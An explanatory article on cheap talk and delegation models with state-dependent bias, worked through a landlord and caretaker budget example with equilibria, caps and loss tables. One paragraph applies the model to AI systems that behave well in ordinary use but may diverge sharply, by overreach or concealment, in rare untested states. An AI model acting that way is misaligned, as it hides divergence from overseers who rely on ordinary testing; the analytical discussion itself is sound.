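# State-dependent bias in cheap talk and optimal delegation

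## What do cheap talk and delegation models assume?

In economic models with state-dependent bias, one party has information that another needs, and the size of their disagreement varies with the facts. In a cheap talk model, the informed party sends messages that cost nothing and that nobody can verify, and the uninformed party then decides. In a delegation model, the uninformed party hands over the decision, usually within limits that she fixes beforehand. Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in work of 1977 and 1984, and Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the model that later work on cheap talk follows. The textbook versions of both models assume a disagreement of constant size. For example, the informed party might always want a budget £1,000 larger than the other party would choose, whatever the facts. The standard results depend on this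 assumption.

### One decision and two ideal actions

Suppose a landlord must set next year's repair budget for a block of flats. She wants to spend exactly what the building needs, but only her caretaker knows how much that is. He lives there and would like to spend £1,000 more. In cheap talk and delegation models, she is the principal, the party whose goals count and who lacks the information, and he is the agent, the informed party who advises or decides. The amount the building needs is the state, written θ. It is between nothing and £10,000, so θ lies between 0 and 1 when measured in units of £10,000. The landlord considers every value in that range equally likely (the state is "uniform on [0,1]").

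Each party has an ideal action in each state, the one that party would most like if the true state is θ. The landlord's is y_P(θ) = θ and the caretaker's is y_A(θ) = θ + 0.1. The difference, 0.1, is the agent's bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and that party's ideal, which is (y − θ)² for her and (y − θ − 0.1)² for him. A budget £2,000 away from a party's ideal is therefore four times as bad for that party as one £1,000 away, and overspending is as bad as underspending by the same amount. Because loss is quadratic, if the principal knows only that θ lies in some range, her best action is the average of θ over that range, and her expected loss is the variance of θ within it. For a uniform state in a range of length L, the variance is L²/12.

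A landlord who never consults the caretaker sets £5,000 and expects a loss of 1/12, about 0.083. Setting £5,000 is the fixed decision, the single action the principal takes when she uses none of the agent's information. Any arrangement with a larger expected loss is worse for her than not consulting the agent.

The models also assume that the agent observes θ exactly. The principal does not know θ but knows its distribution and the size and direction of the agent's bias. The caretaker can say anything in any state, so his messages are not evidence. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that this separates cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure. Payments cannot depend on what the caretaker says, so the landlord cannot pay him a bonus for a modest request or fine him for a large one. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) place *Relational Delegation* in a line of research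 holding that such payments are difficult or impossible in many settings.

### When the agent advises and the principal decides

If the landlord believed every request, a caretaker who wants £1,000 more than the building needs would ask for £4,000 when it needs £3,000. If she anticipates this and deducts £1,000 from every request, he adds £2,000, and so on. He therefore cannot credibly report the exact amount when needs can take any value in a range. If needs came only in steps of £2,500, he would stay honest, because exaggerating by one step would get him £1,500 more than he wants, while the truth would get him only £1,000 less. Wolitzky's example has the same steps but a bias of 3/16 (£1,875), and honesty fails. For any given bias, it fails once the steps are small enough.

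In equilibrium, the agent sends the message that serves him best given how the principal responds, the principal takes her best action given what she learns from each message, and her beliefs follow from his behaviour by Bayes' rule. Vague reports can survive under these conditions. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the agent divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state.

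If the agent's ideal action exceeds the principal's by at least some fixed amount ε in every state, his messages can bring about only finitely many different actions. Higher states make him favour larger actions, so for any two of these actions there is a boundary state in which he is indifferent. He brings about the smaller action only in lower states and the larger only in higher ones. In the boundary state, his ideal action lies between the two. So does the principal's, because the smaller action is her best response to states below the boundary and the larger is her best response to states above it. The two actions must therefore be more than ε apart, and only finitely many such actions fit into the range. This argument for finiteness fails if the bias shrinks to zero in some state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements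 in the original existence proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem still holds.

For the landlord and the caretaker the calculation is short. Let him say "little" when θ is below some boundary a, and "a lot" otherwise. She responds with the average of each interval, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. At the boundary he must be indifferent, or else states just beside it would switch messages. His ideal there, a + 0.1, must then lie exactly halfway between her two responses:

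a + 0.1 = (2a + 1)/4, so a = 0.3.

"Little" leads to a budget of £1,500 and "a lot" leads to £6,500. At θ = 0.3 he would like £4,000, which is £2,500 from either budget. The intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the principal's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031, well under half the loss from the fixed decision.

The principal cannot get a third message. Under Wolitzky's general condition for neighbouring boundaries, a_{n+1} = 2a_n − a_{n−1} + 4b, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 for the bias of 0.1 here. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the range has length 1. Alonso and Matouschek explain the lengthening by noting that the agent always prefers larger projects than the principal does, so his proposals lose credibility as they grow.

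There is also always a less informative "babbling" equilibrium, in which the caretaker's words are unrelated to the state and the landlord ignores them. Theorists usually set it aside, partly because with quadratic losses both parties expect to do better when more information gets through. Wolitzky also reports a test from Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which an equilibrium fails if an agent in the lowest state would rather prove that he is in it. Babbling fails because a caretaker whose building needs nothing gets £5,000 when he wants £1,000, and would be closer to that if he proved the truth and got nothing. In the two-message equilibrium he gets £1,500, which is only £500 too much, so he has no reason to prove it.

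### When the principal sets limits and the agent decides

In Holmström's delegation problem, the principal can also make a binding promise. She commits in advance to a permitted set of actions (the "delegation set" in the literature), from which the agent chooses. Holmström saw that this is equivalent to committing to a full rule that turns each report into an action. Under any such rule, a well-informed agent makes the report that leads to his favourite reachable action, so only the set of reachable actions matters. In his words, quoted by Alonso and Matouschek, delegating authority amounts to asking for information and "promising to act on the information in a particular way". He proved that a best permitted set exists among intervals, but did not work out what it looks like. Melumad and Shibano did so in 1991 for uniform states and particular preferences.

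The simplest permitted set contains every spending level. The caretaker then spends £1,000 too much in every state, and the landlord's loss is 0.1² = 0.010, a third of what she loses by listening to his advice.

A cap, a highest permitted action, does a little better. Under a cap c the caretaker spends his ideal amount up to the state c − 0.1 and spends c in all higher states. The principal's expected loss is

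0.01 × (c − 0.1) + [0.1³ + (1 − c)³]/3,

which is smallest when (1 − c)² = 0.01, at c = 0.9. The loss is then 0.0087. A cap of £9,000 binds when the building needs more than £8,000, and £9,000 is just what the landlord would choose if she knew only that much. (Theorists measure how far a state is from this balance with a quantity called the forward bias.) A floor, or lowest permitted action, would be no use to her, since it could only push the caretaker's spending further up.

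A more elaborate rule would not help in this example either. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard finding that, with quadratic loss and a constant bias, permitting a single interval is optimal if the distribution of states meets a regularity condition, even when the principal may also use lotteries. The uniform distribution meets this condition. Alonso and Matouschek find that for small biases a cap is optimal under almost all common distributions, and they connect this with the practice of letting division managers approve investments up to a certain size.

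### Why delegation often beats advice

The gap between 0.031 and 0.010 illustrates a general result. Dessein (2002) showed that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with him as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Repeating the landlord's calculation for other constant biases shows where the result holds and where it fails. The table lists the principal's expected losses, with those from the most informative equilibrium in the second column.

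| Bias | Advice | Full freedom | Best cap | Fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the loss from relying on advice is roughly a third of the bias, while the loss from giving the adviser full freedom to decide is the bias squared. Halving the bias halves the first loss and quarters the second. An adviser who wants slightly too much has to be vague in everything he says to be believed. If he makes the decision himself, his choice is slightly wrong but follows the facts exactly.

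The order reverses in the bottom row. Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice conveys nothing and the principal makes the fixed decision. Above about 0.29, even the fixed decision is better for her than giving the agent full freedom. The qualification about uncertainty matters as much as the one about conflict. If the landlord already knew that the building needs between £4,000 and £6,000, a fixed £5,000 would give her a loss of only 0.0033, while full freedom for the same caretaker, with the same £1,000 bias, would give her three times that loss.

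Dessein compared advice with complete freedom. He also found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that in some cases she does best to delegate to an intermediary. A principal who can choose any set of permitted actions is in a stronger position, because she can reproduce whatever advice would have achieved. For example, the landlord can permit only the two budgets that the two-message equilibrium produces, £1,500 and £6,500. In that equilibrium the caretaker's message already determined which budget was chosen, and in each state he picked the one he preferred. He makes the same choices when offered the budgets directly, so the landlord's loss is again 0.031. The same construction works for any cheap-talk equilibrium in which the principal does not randomize, which is why Alonso and Matouschek describe such equilibria as a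 form of "menu delegation". This condition rules out little under quadratic loss, where the principal always has a single best action. In other models she may randomize between two actions after hearing a message, which a fixed menu cannot reproduce.

Having copied the menu, she can improve it. Under cheap talk, each action has to be her best response to what the message reveals, but a promise removes that constraint. The best menu of two budgets for this caretaker is £2,600 and £7,400. He now takes the smaller one whenever the building needs less than £4,000, and the loss falls from 0.031 to 0.026. Both budgets are more generous than she would like. Once he has picked £2,600, for example, she knows that the need lies between nothing and £4,000, and would rather pay £2,000. But the higher budgets move the dividing line from £3,000 to £4,000, which splits the range more evenly and so gets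 more information out of him.

Delegation depends on the landlord keeping her promise even when she would rather break it. If a caretaker who is free to choose orders £5,000 of work, he reveals that the building needs £4,000, and the landlord can still ring the builder and cut the order to that amount. If he expects her to do this, he will choose strategically, and the situation becomes one of cheap talk. Alonso and Matouschek, quoting Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, describe decision rights inside a firm as "loaned, not owned". In their model, a long-lived principal faces a succession of agents, so wanting to be believed in future can give her a reason to keep her word today. How close she can get to the ideal cap then depends on her patience.

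### Letting the bias depend on the state

Nothing in the set-up forces the disagreement to be the same everywhere. The bias function records it state by state:

b(θ) = y_A(θ) − y_P(θ).

A positive bias means that the agent wants a larger action than the principal does in that state, and a negative bias means the agent wants a smaller one. A state with zero bias is an agreement state. In *Optimal Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) solved the principal's problem for any continuous bias function. Nearly two decades later, He et al. still take constant bias as their baseline and treat varying bias as an extension.

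Plotted against the state, the constant bias is a flat line, at a height of 0.1 for the caretaker described so far.

For a different caretaker, the line might slope and cross zero. He and the landlord agree about an average year, when the building needs £5,000, but he wants to spend more than she would in a bad year and less in a good one. Their disagreement grows as the year gets further from average. He is an overreacting agent, whose ideal action moves more with the state than the principal's does. An underreacting agent's line slopes the other way. He dislikes upheaval, so he wants to spend less than she would in bad years and more in good ones. Unlike the constant-bias agent, neither type has a general preference for more or less spending, so a cap alone solves only part of the problem.

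The remaining shape is a line that lies flat at zero across nearly the whole range and departs from it sharply in a few rare states. For years the caretaker requests exactly what the landlord would have wanted. Then something unusual happens. After a flood he may want to rebuild the entire ground floor when she would repair it; this is overreach, a divergence in which the agent wants a more extreme action than the principal does. Or a dangerous crack appears that his own neglect has caused, and he would like an ordinary budget that attracts no attention while she would want emergency spending. That is concealment, in which the agent wants an ordinary-looking action and the principal wants an exceptional one. (A sudden jump is not continuous, but a very steep slope is, and serves equally well.)

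A bias that appears only rarely can still cause a substantial loss. When the agent has full freedom, the principal's loss is the average of b(θ)² over all states, and squaring gives large gaps much more weight. An agent who agrees with her in 49 cases out of 50 and differs by 0.7 in the fiftieth causes about the same average loss as one who always wants 0.1 too much. She would notice the second agent's bias within a few decisions, while the first agent could make dozens without showing any.

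This third shape is a natural way to describe an AI system that behaves well in ordinary use. The system's ideal action is the one it would select if every action were open to it, and the term does not imply that the system has desires. Developers train and correct a system on the situations they can supply in quantity, and users judge it by the situations they meet. Both processes push the bias towards zero in common states, but neither does much to reduce the bias in states that seldom or never come up in training or testing. Good conduct in ordinary use is therefore equally compatible with a bias function that is zero everywhere and one that is zero almost everywhere. Whether real systems have the second kind is an empirical question, but a model with a constant bias cannot represent the difference.

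## How much can be communicated when the bias varies with the state?

The caretaker who always wants £1,000 too much can use only two messages, because each message must cover a range of needs £4,000 wider than the one below it. If his bias changes with the state, so do the widening and the number of messages he can credibly use. The direction in which the bias grows matters at least as much as its size.

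### The boundary between two messages

Let the agent divide the range of states at boundaries a_0 = 0 < a_1 < … < a_N = 1, and write x_i for the action the principal takes on hearing that the state lies between a_{i−1} and a_i. With quadratic losses, an equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

x_i = the average of y_P(θ) between a_{i−1} and a_i,

y_A(a_i) = (x_i + x_{i+1})/2.

These conditions, written here for any bias, also determined the caretaker's two messages when the bias was constant. The principal responds optimally to each message, and the agent is indifferent at each boundary. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, state both conditions for a much wider class of preferences, under which the agent's ideal action at a boundary need not be halfway between the two neighbouring actions.

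Suppose again that θ is uniform and y_P(θ) = θ. Each response is then the midpoint of its interval. Writing the agent's ideal action as a_i + b(a_i) and rearranging gives

(a_{i+1} − a_i) − (a_i − a_{i−1}) = 4b(a_i).

The interval above a boundary is longer than the interval below it by four times the bias at that boundary. If that bias is negative, the upper interval is shorter. The agent's bias elsewhere does not affect this difference, provided he still prefers to report the interval that contains the state. He does as long as his ideal action rises with the state.

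### Ten per cent too much and ten per cent too little

Consider a generous caretaker who wants to spend 10 per cent more than the building needs, and a thrifty one who wants to spend 10 per cent less. Both have ideal actions of the form y_A(θ) = kθ, with k = 1.1 for the first and k = 0.9 for the second. Each agrees with the landlord when the building needs nothing, and each disagrees with her most, by £1,000, when it needs £10,000. The bias is (k − 1)θ, and the boundary condition becomes

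a_{i+1} = (4k − 2)a_i − a_{i−1}.

For the generous caretaker, the multiplier 4k − 2 is 2.4. With two messages, a_2 = 2.4a_1 must equal 1, so the boundary is £4,167. With three messages, the boundaries are £2,101 and £5,042. There is no limit to the number of messages he can use. In the limit, each boundary is 0.537 times the one above it, so the boundaries are £5,367, £2,880, £1,546, £830 and so on, approaching zero, and the principal's expected loss is 0.0098.

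The thrifty caretaker has a multiplier of 1.6. He can send two messages, with the boundary at £6,250. A third would require a_2 = 1.6a_1 and a_3 = 1.6a_2 − a_1 = 1.56a_1, which puts the top of the third interval below its bottom, so two is the maximum. The principal's loss with two messages is 0.0247.

| Messages | Generous caretaker (k = 1.1) | Thrifty caretaker (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
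| 2 | 0.0226 | 0.0247 |
| 3 | 0.0130 | impossible |
| 4 | 0.0107 | impossible |
| No limit | 0.0098 | impossible |

The difference comes from where each caretaker is tempted to lie. At any boundary between intervals, the generous caretaker is tempted to send the higher message, but the interval above is so long that claiming to be in it would bring a budget far larger than he wants. Intervals therefore have to get shorter as needs fall towards the agreement state. His bias also shrinks on the way down, so the required shortening gets smaller and smaller, and there is always room for another interval.

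The thrifty caretaker is tempted to send the message for the interval below, so each interval has to be longer than the one above it. But the intervals that need the most space are then the ones closest to zero, where the range ends. As a result, he is vaguest about small repairs, on which he and the landlord almost agree, and has to put every need under £6,250 into a single message.

Neither caretaker can be fully honest. Even with unlimited messages, the generous one reports the exact state only when nothing is needed. His top message covers almost half the range and accounts for about 85 per cent of the principal's loss. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) describes the same pattern in cheap talk with an overreacting sender, whose bias grows with distance from zero. The intervals are narrow near zero and wider further out.

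The gap between the two widens quickly as k moves away from 1. An agent who wants 1 per cent less than the principal can use eight messages, one who wants 5 per cent less can use three, and one who wants 25 per cent less can convey nothing. An agent who wants twice what the principal wants can use infinitely many messages. The loss is then 0.048, compared with 0.083 for the fixed decision.

A comparison with constant bias helps to separate the effect of the bias's direction from that of its size. If the landlord let either of these caretakers spend freely, her expected loss would be the average squared bias, which is 0.0033 for both. It would be the same with an agent who always wanted £577 too much. Under advice, her expected losses differ widely: 0.0098 with the generous caretaker, 0.018 with the constant-bias agent, who can use three messages, and 0.0247 with the thrifty caretaker. All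 three are larger than the loss under full freedom, as Dessein's result for small conflicts suggests, but the generous caretaker's is about three times as large and the thrifty one's more than seven times.

### When is the number of messages unlimited?

Sidartha Gordon worked out the general conditions in an unpublished 2010 manuscript, *On Infinite Cheap Talk Equilibria*, and Gordon (2011), *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, restates its main results. He classifies biases by comparing the agent's and principal's ideal actions in the lowest and highest states. A bias is outward if the agent's ideal action is at least as high as the principal's in the highest state and at least as low as hers in the lowest. It is inward if the agent wants a higher action than she does in the lowest state and a lower one in the highest. For any bias, equilibria exist either with every number of messages from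 one up to some maximum, or with every whole number of messages. There is a maximum if the agent always wants a higher action than the principal, or always a lower one, and no maximum if the bias is outward.

The generous caretaker barely qualifies as outward, since he agrees with the landlord at the bottom and wants more at the top. The caretaker who agrees with her about an average year but overreacts to good and bad ones also qualifies, and his narrow intervals cluster on both sides of £5,000. Between the two ends, the theorem requires only that the bias be continuous, so an outward agent can disagree with the principal in a complicated way in the middle and still have equilibria of every size.

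An agreement state does not guarantee fine communication, as the thrifty caretaker example shows. Agreement across most of the range does not guarantee it either. *Toxic Types and Infectious Communication Breakdown* (Eliaz and Frug, 2021) proves that even very rare disagreement states make messages coarse in all states.

The number of messages is also a poor guide to how much the principal learns. Suppose the generous caretaker wants an extra £10 on top of his 10 per cent, so that he never quite agrees with the landlord. Equilibria with infinitely many messages disappear, and the maximum falls to nine. Yet the landlord's loss with nine messages is 0.0101, hardly more than the 0.0098 in the infinite equilibrium without the extra £10. Nine intervals divide the range about as finely as the caretaker's bias allows, because in the infinite equilibrium all the intervals below the top nine lie within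 £40 of zero.

In some settings the principal can move the agreement state. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies households that report their valuations of electricity to an aggregator, a regulated body that decides how much each household receives. A household's ideal consumption depends on its valuation and the tariff. The aggregator also considers the cost of supply, which rises with total load, so its ideal allocation responds less to the household's valuation than the household's ideal does. The household is therefore an overreacting agent. The tariff, announced in advance, determines the valuation at which the two agree.

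The number of possible messages is unlimited if that valuation lies within the range the household might have, and finite if the tariff pushes it outside. This result requires that the same households receive a positive supply whatever anyone reports. Otherwise, each household's best report depends on what it expects the others to say. Munif and colleagues calculate the single tariff that minimizes the average squared bias across households. In their simulations, this tariff achieves most of the welfare gain from full information, provided that households coordinate on informative equilibria.

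### Where a varying bias comes from

In Jeremy Stein's 1989 paper *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, the US Federal Reserve knows its own policy aims and the markets do not. Prices today respond to what traders expect the Fed to do later, so the Fed gains if they expect a larger change than it will eventually want to make. This gives it a reason to exaggerate. The bias is zero when the Fed plans no change and grows with the size of the change in either direction. Traders would therefore discount an exact announcement. Stein concludes that the Fed can still convey some information by announcing ranges, which gives central bankers a reason to be imprecise even when they know exactly what they intend.

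In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek derived a bias that varies with the state from the need to coordinate. In their model, a firm has two divisions. Each division's decision should suit its local conditions, which only its own manager knows, and should also be close to the other division's decision. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally, while each manager cares more about his own.

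A small calculation shows how this leads to exaggeration. Measure local conditions θ from their average, and let each division's loss be the squared gap between its decision and its conditions plus the squared gap between the two decisions. Suppose the first manager convinces headquarters that his conditions are m, while it expects average conditions in the second division. Headquarters then sets the first decision at 3m/5 and drags the second along to 2m/5. A manager who cares only about his own division loses

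(3m/5 − θ)² + (m/5)²,

which is smallest at m = 1.5θ. He would like headquarters to believe that conditions are half as far again from average as they really are, because part of the cost of adapting falls on the other division. In average conditions he has no reason to mislead anyone. This is the generous caretaker's problem with k = 1.5 and the agreement state in the middle of the range, so equilibria with infinitely many messages exist.

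As coordination becomes more important, the manager wants to exaggerate more, by a factor approaching two. This is why Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found that a greater need for coordination worsens communication between managers and headquarters. It improves communication between the managers themselves, because each has more reason to want the other to know what he will do. They concluded that a firm may do better to leave decisions to its divisions even when coordination is very important, as long as the managers' interests are not too far apart.

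In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2023) derive a similar disagreement from the cost of adapting, which the receiver bears and the sender does not. The disagreement grows with the size of the adaptation, without limit if the state can take any value. Stretching the distribution of states by a constant factor changes the payoffs from communication and from simple delegation in the same proportion. Convex transformations, which make extreme states more extreme relative to ordinary ones, reduce only the payoffs from communication. The worked example suggests why. Doubling every need doubles every boundary between messages, so the pattern of messages stays the same. If probability shifts towards extreme needs instead, more needs fall in the long intervals where the generous caretaker's messages are least precise.

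### When advice hurts the adviser

With a constant bias b, the agent's expected loss is always the principal's plus b², so the two rank all equilibria in the same order. With a varying bias they may not. For any agent whose ideal action is a straight line with slope k, a few lines of algebra give

agent's expected loss = a constant − (2k − 1) × (variance of the principal's action).

When the principal learns more, her action varies more and her loss is smaller. The agent also gains from any improvement in the principal's information if k is above one half, but loses if k is below one half. Overreacting agents always have k above one half. Consistent with this, Munif and colleagues find that both sides expect to gain from more informative reporting in their electricity model.

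Agents like this can still end up advising. A cautious caretaker might agree with the landlord about an average year but hate change so much that he wants to spend £4,000 when nothing is needed and only £6,000 when £10,000 is needed, which gives him a slope of 0.2. If the landlord never asks him, she spends £5,000, and his expected loss is 0.0033. But there is also an equilibrium in which he tells her whether needs are above or below £5,000, and she spends £7,500 or £2,500. Her expected loss then falls from 0.083 to 0.021, while his rises to 0.041, twelve times what it is when she never asks.

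When the building needs £4,000, he would like to spend £4,800. If he says "below", she sets a budget of £2,500, which is £2,300 too small for him. If he says "above", she sets £7,500, which is £2,700 too large. He would prefer not to be consulted, but once she is listening, he can do no better than truthfully say "below".

Earlier work had suggested that both parties would agree to set up a communication channel. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that when each party's ideal action is a linear function of the state and the parties disagree enough, the decision maker gains from a channel and the informed party loses. This holds whether or not the decision maker can commit to a rule for using what she hears. Melumad and Shibano offer this result as a possible reason why laws limit the information that decision makers may extract, and why some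 parties try to avoid talking before a decision.

### Which equilibrium should one expect?

Most applications of cheap talk assume that the parties reach the equilibrium with the most messages. This assumption is well supported when the bias is constant. Crawford and Sobel gave a regularity condition under which both parties expect to do better with every additional message, and the uniform case with quadratic losses and constant bias meets that condition.

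This reasoning can fail when the bias is inward. Gordon's example is a family of agents who agree with the principal at θ = 0.5 and underreact on both sides, with y_A(θ) = c + (1 − 2c)θ for some c between 0 and 0.5. The cautious caretaker has c = 0.4. With c = 0.1, the caretaker wants to spend between £1,000 and £9,000, and an equilibrium can have at most four messages. In the four-message equilibrium, the two outer messages cover only needs below £833 and above £9,167, which leaves two middle intervals more than £4,000 wide. The principal's loss is 0.0122. With three messages, the boundaries are £2,727 and £7,273 and her loss is lower, at 0.0112. This caretaker also prefers three messages, because the slope of y_A is 0.8.

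The test from Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which requires that an agent in the lowest state not want to prove he is in it, also depends on the direction of the bias. It uses the lowest state because an agent who always wants more never gains by being mistaken for someone who needs less. If the agent always wants less, as the thrifty caretaker does except at zero, the test uses the highest state instead and still works, rejecting the uninformative equilibrium and keeping the one with two messages. With an inward bias, the lowest and highest states are both candidates. Gordon points out that in some such games, an agent at one of the two ends would rather reveal himself in every equilibrium, so requiring both to be content could leave no equilibrium. In the example with c = 0.1, the three-message and four-message equilibria both pass at both ends, so the test does not rule out either.

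Gordon's alternative, iterative stability, does not require specifying a special state in advance. Behaviour starts slightly away from an equilibrium. The principal responds optimally to the agent's current use of messages, the agent adjusts his messages to her responses, and the process repeats. The equilibrium is stable if this process leads back to it from every sufficiently small disturbance, including one that introduces a new message used only at the very end of the range.

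Suppose the cautious caretaker and his landlord have settled on the two-message equilibrium, and the dividing line slips from £5,000 to £5,100. The average need on each side of the line rises by £50, so the landlord raises both budgets by £50. The caretaker's preferred spending changes so little with the state that his point of indifference moves to £5,250. In later rounds it moves to £5,625, £6,563 and £8,906, after which he calls every need "below" and the landlord is back to spending £5,000 whatever he says. Gordon finds that the uninformative equilibrium is the only stable one for all values of c above 0.25. These values correspond to slopes below one half, the same agents whom information hurts. The threshold for stability is also one half because moving the line by £100 moves the midpoint between the landlord's two budgets by £50. If the agent's ideal action changes by less than 50p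 per pound of need, his point of indifference then moves by more than £100.

For other biases his results depend on the ends of the range:

- If the agent wants at least as much as the principal in the highest state, or at most as much in the lowest, and the number of messages has a maximum, then apart from knife-edge cases there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and it uses the maximum number. The thrifty caretaker's two-message equilibrium is an instance.
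- If the bias is inward and the number has a maximum, a stable equilibrium exists outside knife-edge cases, with either the maximum number of messages or one fewer. In symmetric games with at most one equilibrium of each size, it is always one fewer. For c = 0.1 this picks out three messages, the equilibrium that both parties prefer.
- If the bias is outward, no equilibrium with finitely many messages is stable.

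The generous caretaker illustrates the last result. If he and the landlord use two messages and he begins to say "next to nothing" when needs are close to zero, she responds with a budget close to zero. He prefers this budget for a wider range of small needs than he first used the message for, so he sends it for more of them until three messages are in regular use. The process can then repeat. Gordon does not define stability for infinite equilibria and leaves the choice among them open, but this example has only one.

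Gordon and colleagues select an equilibrium by assuming instead that messages have a shared order before the game starts. Both parties know that a higher message never indicates a lower state. This gives meaning even to unused messages. If the agent sends the middle one of three messages in every state, the principal would take the lowest as coming from state 0 and the highest as coming from state 1. They then repeatedly delete strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another. When the agent always wants more than the principal and the regularity condition holds, only the equilibrium with the most messages survives, and repeated best responses lead to it from any ordered starting point. In that equilibrium, the agent exaggerates by using only the highest messages available, and the principal interprets them correctly.

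When the bias is outward, equilibria exist with any number of messages, so the size of the vocabulary limits how much can be communicated. Under at least one order of deletion, every available message stays in use, which rules out the uninformative outcome. With the generous caretaker, a small vocabulary adds little to the landlord's loss, which is 0.0107 with four words and 0.0098 with an unlimited supply.

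A shared order of messages gives the cautious caretaker no reason to speak. If he claimed that the building needs nothing, he would get a budget of zero, and if he claimed that it needs everything, he would get £10,000. In every state, he likes both of these less than the £5,000 that the landlord spends without asking.

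## Which actions should a principal permit when the bias varies?

With a constant bias and a uniform state, the landlord does best to permit every budget up to a cap. With a varying bias, the best permitted set may have a cap, a floor, both, neither, or a gap in the middle. Alonso and Matouschek's solution covers all these cases for general distributions of the state. Two quantities, forward bias and backward bias, determine where the limits go. When losses are quadratic, a short calculation about adding an action to the permitted set gives both quantities.

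### How an agent uses a permitted set

A caretaker with quadratic losses picks the permitted budget closest to his ideal. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, call the resulting pattern "escalators and stairs". On an escalator, the caretaker's ideal budget is permitted, so his spending rises smoothly with the need. On a stair, his ideal is forbidden, and he spends the same permitted amount over a range of needs. Spending jumps from one stair to the next when his ideal is halfway between the two amounts, but it does not jump between an escalator and a stair. Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that an agent will follow a rule made of such pieces if and only if the pieces join in this way.

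Suppose the landlord's highest permitted budget is y₁ and she considers adding a higher one, y₂. The caretaker will use it in every state above s, the state where his ideal is (y₁ + y₂)/2. In each of those states her loss changes from (y₁ − y_P)² to (y₂ − y_P)², a difference of (y₂ − y₁)(y₁ + y₂ − 2y_P). Since y₁ + y₂ is twice his ideal at s, adding up over all the states above s gives

change in expected loss = 2(y₂ − y₁) × S(s),

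S(s) = Pr(θ ≥ s) × [y_A(s) − average of y_P over states above s].

S(s) is the forward bias at s. If it is negative, the new action lowers her loss.

Suppose the caretaker who always wants £1,000 too much has a highest permitted budget of £5,000. If the landlord also permits £6,000, he will choose it whenever his ideal budget exceeds £5,500, which happens when the building needs more than £4,500. Needs above £4,500 average £7,250, well over £5,500. Forward bias is 0.55 × (0.55 − 0.725) = −0.096, and the landlord's expected loss falls by 0.019.

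The landlord can also work downwards, adding a lower budget to a set whose lowest is y₂. The caretaker then uses the new budget in all states below s, and her loss changes by −2(y₂ − y₁) × T(s), where

T(s) = Pr(θ ≤ s) × [y_A(s) − average of y_P over states below s].

T(s) is the backward bias, and a lower action helps her if it is positive.

The principal can build any set of permitted actions by starting with the lowest and adding higher ones one step at a time. Her expected loss is therefore the loss from permitting only the lowest action plus, for each step, twice the step's size times the forward bias at the state where the agent switches to the higher action. A continuous range of actions counts as many tiny steps. This formula is enough to decide whether to delegate, where to set the limits, and whether to leave a gap.

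### When any freedom beats a fixed decision

The landlord gains from giving the caretaker some choice if and only if there is a state s at which

average of y_P below s < y_A(s) < average of y_P above s.

In such a state s, forward bias is negative and backward bias is positive. If the caretaker's ideal budget in s is above the principal's fixed decision of £5,000, she can reduce her loss by permitting both £5,000 and one larger budget, chosen so that he switches between them at s. If his ideal budget is below £5,000, she can add a smaller budget instead. If no such state exists, adding a larger or smaller budget never reduces her loss.

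This is a weak requirement. A caretaker who always wants to overspend by the same amount meets it as long as the excess is below £5,000, although his advice is already worthless at £2,500. But some agents fail it, such as one who wants to spend only 40 per cent of what the building needs. At every state s his ideal is 0.4s, which is less than the average need below s, 0.5s, so backward bias is negative everywhere. The landlord should set spending at £5,000 herself, even though the two agree when the building needs nothing.

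### Where caps and floors go

The landlord gains from permitting higher budgets as long as forward bias is negative at the state where the caretaker would choose them. The gain ends where forward bias reaches zero and turns positive, so the best cap is the caretaker's ideal budget in that state. This cap equals the average of the landlord's ideal budgets over the states where it binds. By the mirror-image argument, the best floor is the caretaker's ideal budget in the state where backward bias is zero.

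For a uniform state, y_P(θ) = θ and a caretaker whose ideal is the straight line y_A(θ) = c + kθ, the two quantities are

S(θ) = (1 − θ) × [c − ½ + (k − ½)θ],

T(θ) = θ × [c + (k − ½)θ].

The generous caretaker who wants 10 per cent more than the building needs has c = 0 and k = 1.1. Forward bias is zero when 0.6θ = 0.5, at θ = 0.833, and his ideal there is 0.917. The landlord should let him spend up to £9,167, a limit that binds when the building needs more than £8,333. Her expected loss has two parts:

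0.01 × 0.833³/3 + 0.167³/12 = 0.0019 + 0.0004 = 0.0023.

Full freedom would cost her 0.0033. Backward bias is positive in every state above zero, so she needs no floor.

The thrifty caretaker, who wants to spend 10 per cent less than the landlord, has k = 0.9. Forward bias is (1 − θ)(0.4θ − 0.5), which is negative in every state below the top, and backward bias is 0.4θ², which is positive in every state above the bottom. Neither a cap nor a floor helps, so the landlord should let him choose any budget, at a loss of 0.0033. A floor does not help because he underspends most when needs are large, while a floor raises spending only when needs are small and he is already nearly right. No permitted set can raise his spending in expensive years alone, because it would have to exclude budgets that he uses correctly in cheaper years.

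So the caretaker who was much the better adviser is the one who needs a limit when he decides for himself.

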